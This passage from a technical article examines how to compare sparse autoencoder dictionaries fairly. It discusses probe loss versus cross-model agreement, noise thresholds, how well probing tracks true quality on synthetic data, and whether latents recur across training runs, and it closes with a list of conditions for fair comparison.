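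To measure how well two models agree on a latent, the researchers took the 50 test images that most strongly activated it through each model and counted their labels. They then added up the smaller of the two counts for each label and divided by the sum of the larger counts. For example, if one model's images show 40 dogs and 10 cats and the other's show 30 dogs and 20 cats, the agreement is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67. The table gives the average agreement over latents and pairs of models, alongside the probe losses.

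| Choice of active latents | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement | Loss, CLIP image | Loss, CLIP text | Loss, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (full method) | Yes | 0.80 | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Shared | No | 0.73 | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| USAE | – | 0.22 | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

Of the four variants, the full method has the highest agreement and also the highest probe loss for every model. Anyone choosing among the four by probe loss would reject the one that best achieves what the researchers wanted. Compared with USAE, the full method does better on both measures, with much higher agreement and losses about 0.1 lower.

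The standard errors of the losses, calculated across the 432 labels, are between 0.002 and 0.006. If we treat the averages as independent, six of the nine comparisons between the full method and the other variants show a higher loss for the full method by more than two standard errors of the difference. The largest gap, 0.074 on the text encoder, is almost 11 standard errors. But on the image encoder, the full method and the shared variant without cross-reconstruction are tied, with losses of 0.5354 and 0.5336. The remaining two gaps, of 0.012 and 0.014, would also exceed two standard errors if the losses were strongly correlated across labels, but we can't tell from the published averages whether they are.

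These errors also leave out variation between training runs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so we don't know how much the losses would change if they retrained each variant.

The agreement measure is also limited because the shared choice by itself makes the three models' labels more similar. Under it, an image can activate a latent only if that latent is in the set chosen for all three models, so the three lists of top images come from much the same pool. A separate task would help check whether the agreement has practical value.

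The researchers used the latents to locate named objects in photographs from COCO. They made heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affected one of two quantities, and measured how well each map overlapped with the object's true outline. The first quantity was the similarity between the picture's latent values and those of the object's name in CLIP's text encoder. The second was the total activation of latents that often fire for that object.

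| Quantity and image model | Shared choice | Separate choice | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the name, DINO | 0.143 | 0.129 | 0.100 |
| Similarity to the name, CLIP | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.023 |
| Total activation, DINO | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.096 |
| Total activation, CLIP | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.035 |

The shared dictionary did best in all four tests. Its largest lead was in comparing CLIP's pictures with names, which depends on a latent meaning the same thing in both encoders. The researchers give no error estimates for these scores and don't state whether the variants used cross-reconstruction, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence, and the lead of 0.001 shows nothing. All the dictionaries did worse than CLIP's original activations, which scored 0.157. Still, these results give no sign that the shared dictionary's higher probe losses made it worse at finding objects.

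### Why probe loss and agreement can diverge

The search for the best latent explains how a dictionary can have low losses without agreement. Write $L_m(i)$ for the loss of latent $i$ on some label when a probe reads it through model $m$. The published losses come from a separate search for each model, so their average over the three models is

$$\frac13\sum_m\min_i L_m(i).$$

The best latent for "dog" could be latent 12 in DINO and latent 4,000 in CLIP, and this average would not change if it were the same latent in both. A probing test of alignment would have to choose one latent for all three models,

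$$\min_i\frac13\sum_m L_m(i).$$

This loss cannot be lower than the average from separate searches. The difference would measure how much the loss rises when the same latent must be used everywhere. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did not report this version.

The separate searches do not explain why the full method's losses are higher. The shared choice alone doesn't seem to be responsible either, because without cross-reconstruction it raised agreement from 0.17 to 0.73 but changed each of the three losses by less than two standard errors. Adding cross-reconstruction to the shared choice raised agreement by another 0.07, the text loss by 0.070 and the DINO loss by 0.022. With separate choice, cross-reconstruction also raised the text loss but lowered the loss on CLIP's image encoder.

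The share of dead latents does not fit the pattern either. In the full method, 15.6 per cent of latents are dead in every model. In CLIP's image encoder, the separate variant with cross-reconstruction has slightly more dead latents (16.5 per cent) and the lowest loss. In the text encoder, 45 per cent of the variant's latents are dead, yet its loss is lower than the full method's.

A more plausible cause is the on/off conversion. Under the full method, training rewards each encoder for giving every latent in the shared set some positive value, because the other models' decoders may need it. The text encoder might give the dog latent a small value when a caption barely suggests a dog and a large value when it mentions one. The probe would treat both as "on". If this is the cause, the full method's losses should fall more than the others' when the probe receives graded values.

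Alternatively, cross-reconstruction may favour content that all three models can represent. Captions usually omit many details of a picture, so the shared latents might represent broader concepts than many of the labels. In that case, the full method should lose most on specific labels such as "poodle" and little on general ones such as "animal". Open Images arranges its labels in a hierarchy, so researchers could check this without training new dictionaries.

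Good probe losses do not require good reconstruction either. With separate choice, the dictionary explained only 7 per cent of the variance in DINO's activations, compared with 69 per cent with shared choice. The researchers do not say which separate-choice variant this was, but it reconstructs some models' activations from others', which suggests that it was trained with cross-reconstruction. If so, it has the lowest probe loss for DINO in the table.

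### When is a difference larger than the noise?

A ranking of dictionaries is informative only if it reflects their quality and repeating the test would produce the same order. Chanin checked Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark by repeating its tests on one dictionary, comparing the tests' scores with known quality on synthetic data, and tracking the scores during training.

The repetitions gave the smallest reliable differences mentioned earlier. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. At 95 per cent confidence, the usual multiplier is 1.96, but it rises to 2.78 when $s$ comes from only five runs, as it does here. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

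$$2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s.$$

For the dictionary with 65,000 latents, the smallest gap that is reliable from one run of each dictionary is 0.035 by default and 0.004 with 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.029 between their trained dictionary and its frozen-decoder baseline. That would not have been reliable from one run of each, though they averaged over three.

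The thresholds vary between dictionaries. By the same formula, the default test needs a difference of about 0.016 for a Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents and 0.012 for one on Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama dictionary, the version with 113 datasets was as noisy as the default. Researchers who need a precise threshold should repeat the test on their own dictionaries.

### How well does probing track known quality?

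For the second check, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, whose true feature directions are known. The dictionaries covered five types at seven levels of L0. To measure each dictionary's quality, Chanin paired each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that maximized the total cosine similarity between their directions, and then averaged the similarity across the pairs.

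Each probing task was to detect whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three, was present in an activation. The combinations imitate labels that cover several features, as "starts with L" may do. Since each dictionary had 4,096 latents, Chanin expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 features, and used the rarer ones as a control.

On the common features, single-latent accuracy had a rank correlation of +0.70 with quality, where +1 would mean that the two put the dictionaries in the same order. The correlation was +0.48 on combinations of common features and +0.01 on the rare features. A correlation near zero is desirable on the rare features because a good score there would not come from the dictionary having learned them.

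This is direct evidence that comparing probe scores can identify better dictionaries. The result is somewhat surprising because the measure of quality uses decoder directions, which the probe ignores. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so a dictionary with better directions probably tends to have better latent values too. The correlation need not hold for dictionaries whose encoder and decoder no longer match, such as one with a shuffled decoder.

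Probing was less successful at ranking how accurately latents fire. Chanin also used F1 to measure whether each latent was on when its feature was present and off when it was absent. For common features, the correlation between F1 and single-latent accuracy was only +0.31. This fits the earlier point that the accuracy test does not penalise latents for firing too often.

All 35 dictionaries had the same width, so the experiment does not test comparisons between widths. The results also depend on the artificial data. When features fired more often or varied more in strength, 16-latent probing on the rare features correlated with quality at about +0.7, compared with +0.23 in the original data. Latents for common features may have stood in for the rare ones.

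A probing task can also be so easy that it doesn't distinguish between dictionaries. With 16 latents in the probe, almost every trained dictionary detected single common features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries that both score near 100 per cent can therefore have very different directions. Probe accuracy tracked true quality more closely on harder tasks. With 16 latents, the correlation between them was +0.49 for single features and +0.87 for combinations.

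Saturation is less of a problem for single-latent tests on real language models. On the four public dictionaries in the audit, these tests had accuracies between 0.69 and 0.78, well below the ceiling.

### The case for probing on many datasets

The third check tested whether the benchmark could distinguish real dictionaries during training. Chanin trained four dictionaries that were meant to be easy to distinguish (two types, each at two levels of L0) and evaluated them at 28 points in training. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the dictionaries by the fluctuation within each dictionary's training. A ratio of 1 means the differences between dictionaries are no larger than the fluctuations.

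The ratio was 4.2 for the default single-latent test and between 5.4 and 6.6 for probing on 113 datasets, depending on the number of latents. It was 1.8 for scores based on written descriptions of latents. Reconstruction error was much more stable, with a ratio of 14.2, but it does not measure whether latents match concepts.

Scores on both versions of probing improved as the dictionaries trained, as a measure of quality should. Two of the benchmark's other tests remove selected latents and measure the effect on other probes. When these tests removed many latents, scores on both got worse with training, and one gave a perfect synthetic dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin found probing on many datasets to be the most reliable metric tested.

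The audit supports using probes to compare dictionaries, and it suggests that using many more datasets and choosing the probe's penalty by cross-validation would improve the comparisons. The version with 113 datasets makes both changes to the default, so the audit can't show how much each contributes. Chanin also ran the synthetic tasks with ordinary sparse probing rather than that version, so the best evidence for low noise and the best evidence for tracking true quality come from different tests.

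Closely related dictionaries are harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary, with three random seeds each, that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries they sampled at each training step. On the default single-latent test, the choice of variant accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in scores, the training seed for 71 per cent, and fluctuations between checkpoints for the rest.

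Each of the three seeds produced a different winner on that test. Picking winners at random from the four variants would do this 37.5 per cent of the time, so the disagreement only illustrates the noise. But the variant accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in the single-latent test on 113 datasets, a share that pure noise would almost never produce. Even so, the same variant did not win on all three seeds until the probe could use five latents.

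Repeating a test on the same two dictionaries can show that one scores higher than the other, but a claim about the methods that produced them also requires training several dictionaries with each method.

### Similar scores from dictionaries that do not recur

If researchers train a dictionary twice, they may get similar probe scores from different sets of latents. This matters to anyone who treats an individual latent as a discovery about the model.

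Choi and colleagues trained each type of dictionary with three seeds and matched latents across runs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. For the CLIP dictionaries described above, the average cosine similarity between paired latents was 0.53 for the ReLU method and 0.78 for ConSDL. Yet both methods had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.55 when probed with five latents. With one latent, ConSDL scored slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.48.

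ConSDL finds the latent values for each input by searching for a good sparse combination of the dictionary's directions, while an ordinary SAE computes the values in one step with an encoder. ConSDL also penalises latents that point in nearly the same direction and fire together.

Another method, iSAE, recurred much better than ReLU, with a similarity of 0.68, but scored only 0.50 on five-latent probing. Ranking the two by probe score would therefore put ReLU first.

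High recurrence doesn't prove success either, since a method could make the same mistake in every run. On synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between recurrence and recovery of the true directions, so recurrence is useful supporting evidence. But when they added a step that corrects the latent values and left out the penalty on similar latents, recurrence on CLIP rose to 0.85, and only 55 per cent of the latents were neither dead nor near-duplicates. Comparisons of recurrence should therefore include a count of duplicates.

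Ghosh and colleagues found a similar separation when they varied the amount of training data. For one BatchTopK configuration on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80, single-latent accuracy did not improve steadily with more data. It was 0.732 after 5 million tokens, 0.787 after 25 million, 0.729 after 50 million and 0.765 after 500 million. The drop of 0.058 between 25 and 50 million tokens is larger than the test's noise on a dictionary of this size, so differences between training runs are a likely cause.

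Their measure of recurrence did improve steadily. They compared BatchTopK dictionaries with one trained on 500 million tokens, and counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in that larger run. The share of recovered latents rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million.

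This comparison uses a single reference run, so it does not show how often latents would recur if the researchers repeated the training on the same data. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different starting weights might have even fewer latents in common.

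### Conditions for a fair comparison

- The measure has to fit the purpose. If the purpose is cross-model alignment, researchers should test the same latent in every model, because separate searches ranked Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' best-aligned variant last.
- Width and L0 should match, and the numbers of live latents should be similar. Where they can't match, researchers should report scores over a range of values, together with absorption. The six ReLU dictionaries had almost equal probing scores but very different amounts of absorption.
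- The labels should include both broad and specific concepts, with separate results for each. Otherwise, the balance of labels may decide between one latent for beer and five for its parts.
- The ranking should hold for graded and on/off values, and when the search includes every latent. Dictionaries P and Q change places when only the form of the values changes.
- Researchers should use the same inputs for both dictionaries, subtract the losses label by label, and report the error of the difference. Separate averages left two of the full method's nine gaps unresolved.
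- A claim about a training method needs several training runs of each method. In the Matryoshka comparison, the seed mattered far more to the default single-latent score than the variant did.
- The tasks should be numerous and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Scores above 99 per cent concealed large differences in quality on the synthetic data.
- If individual latents are the object of study, the comparison should also report how well they recur and how many are duplicates. The ReLU and ConSDL dictionaries tied on five-latent probing although one recurred much better than the other.
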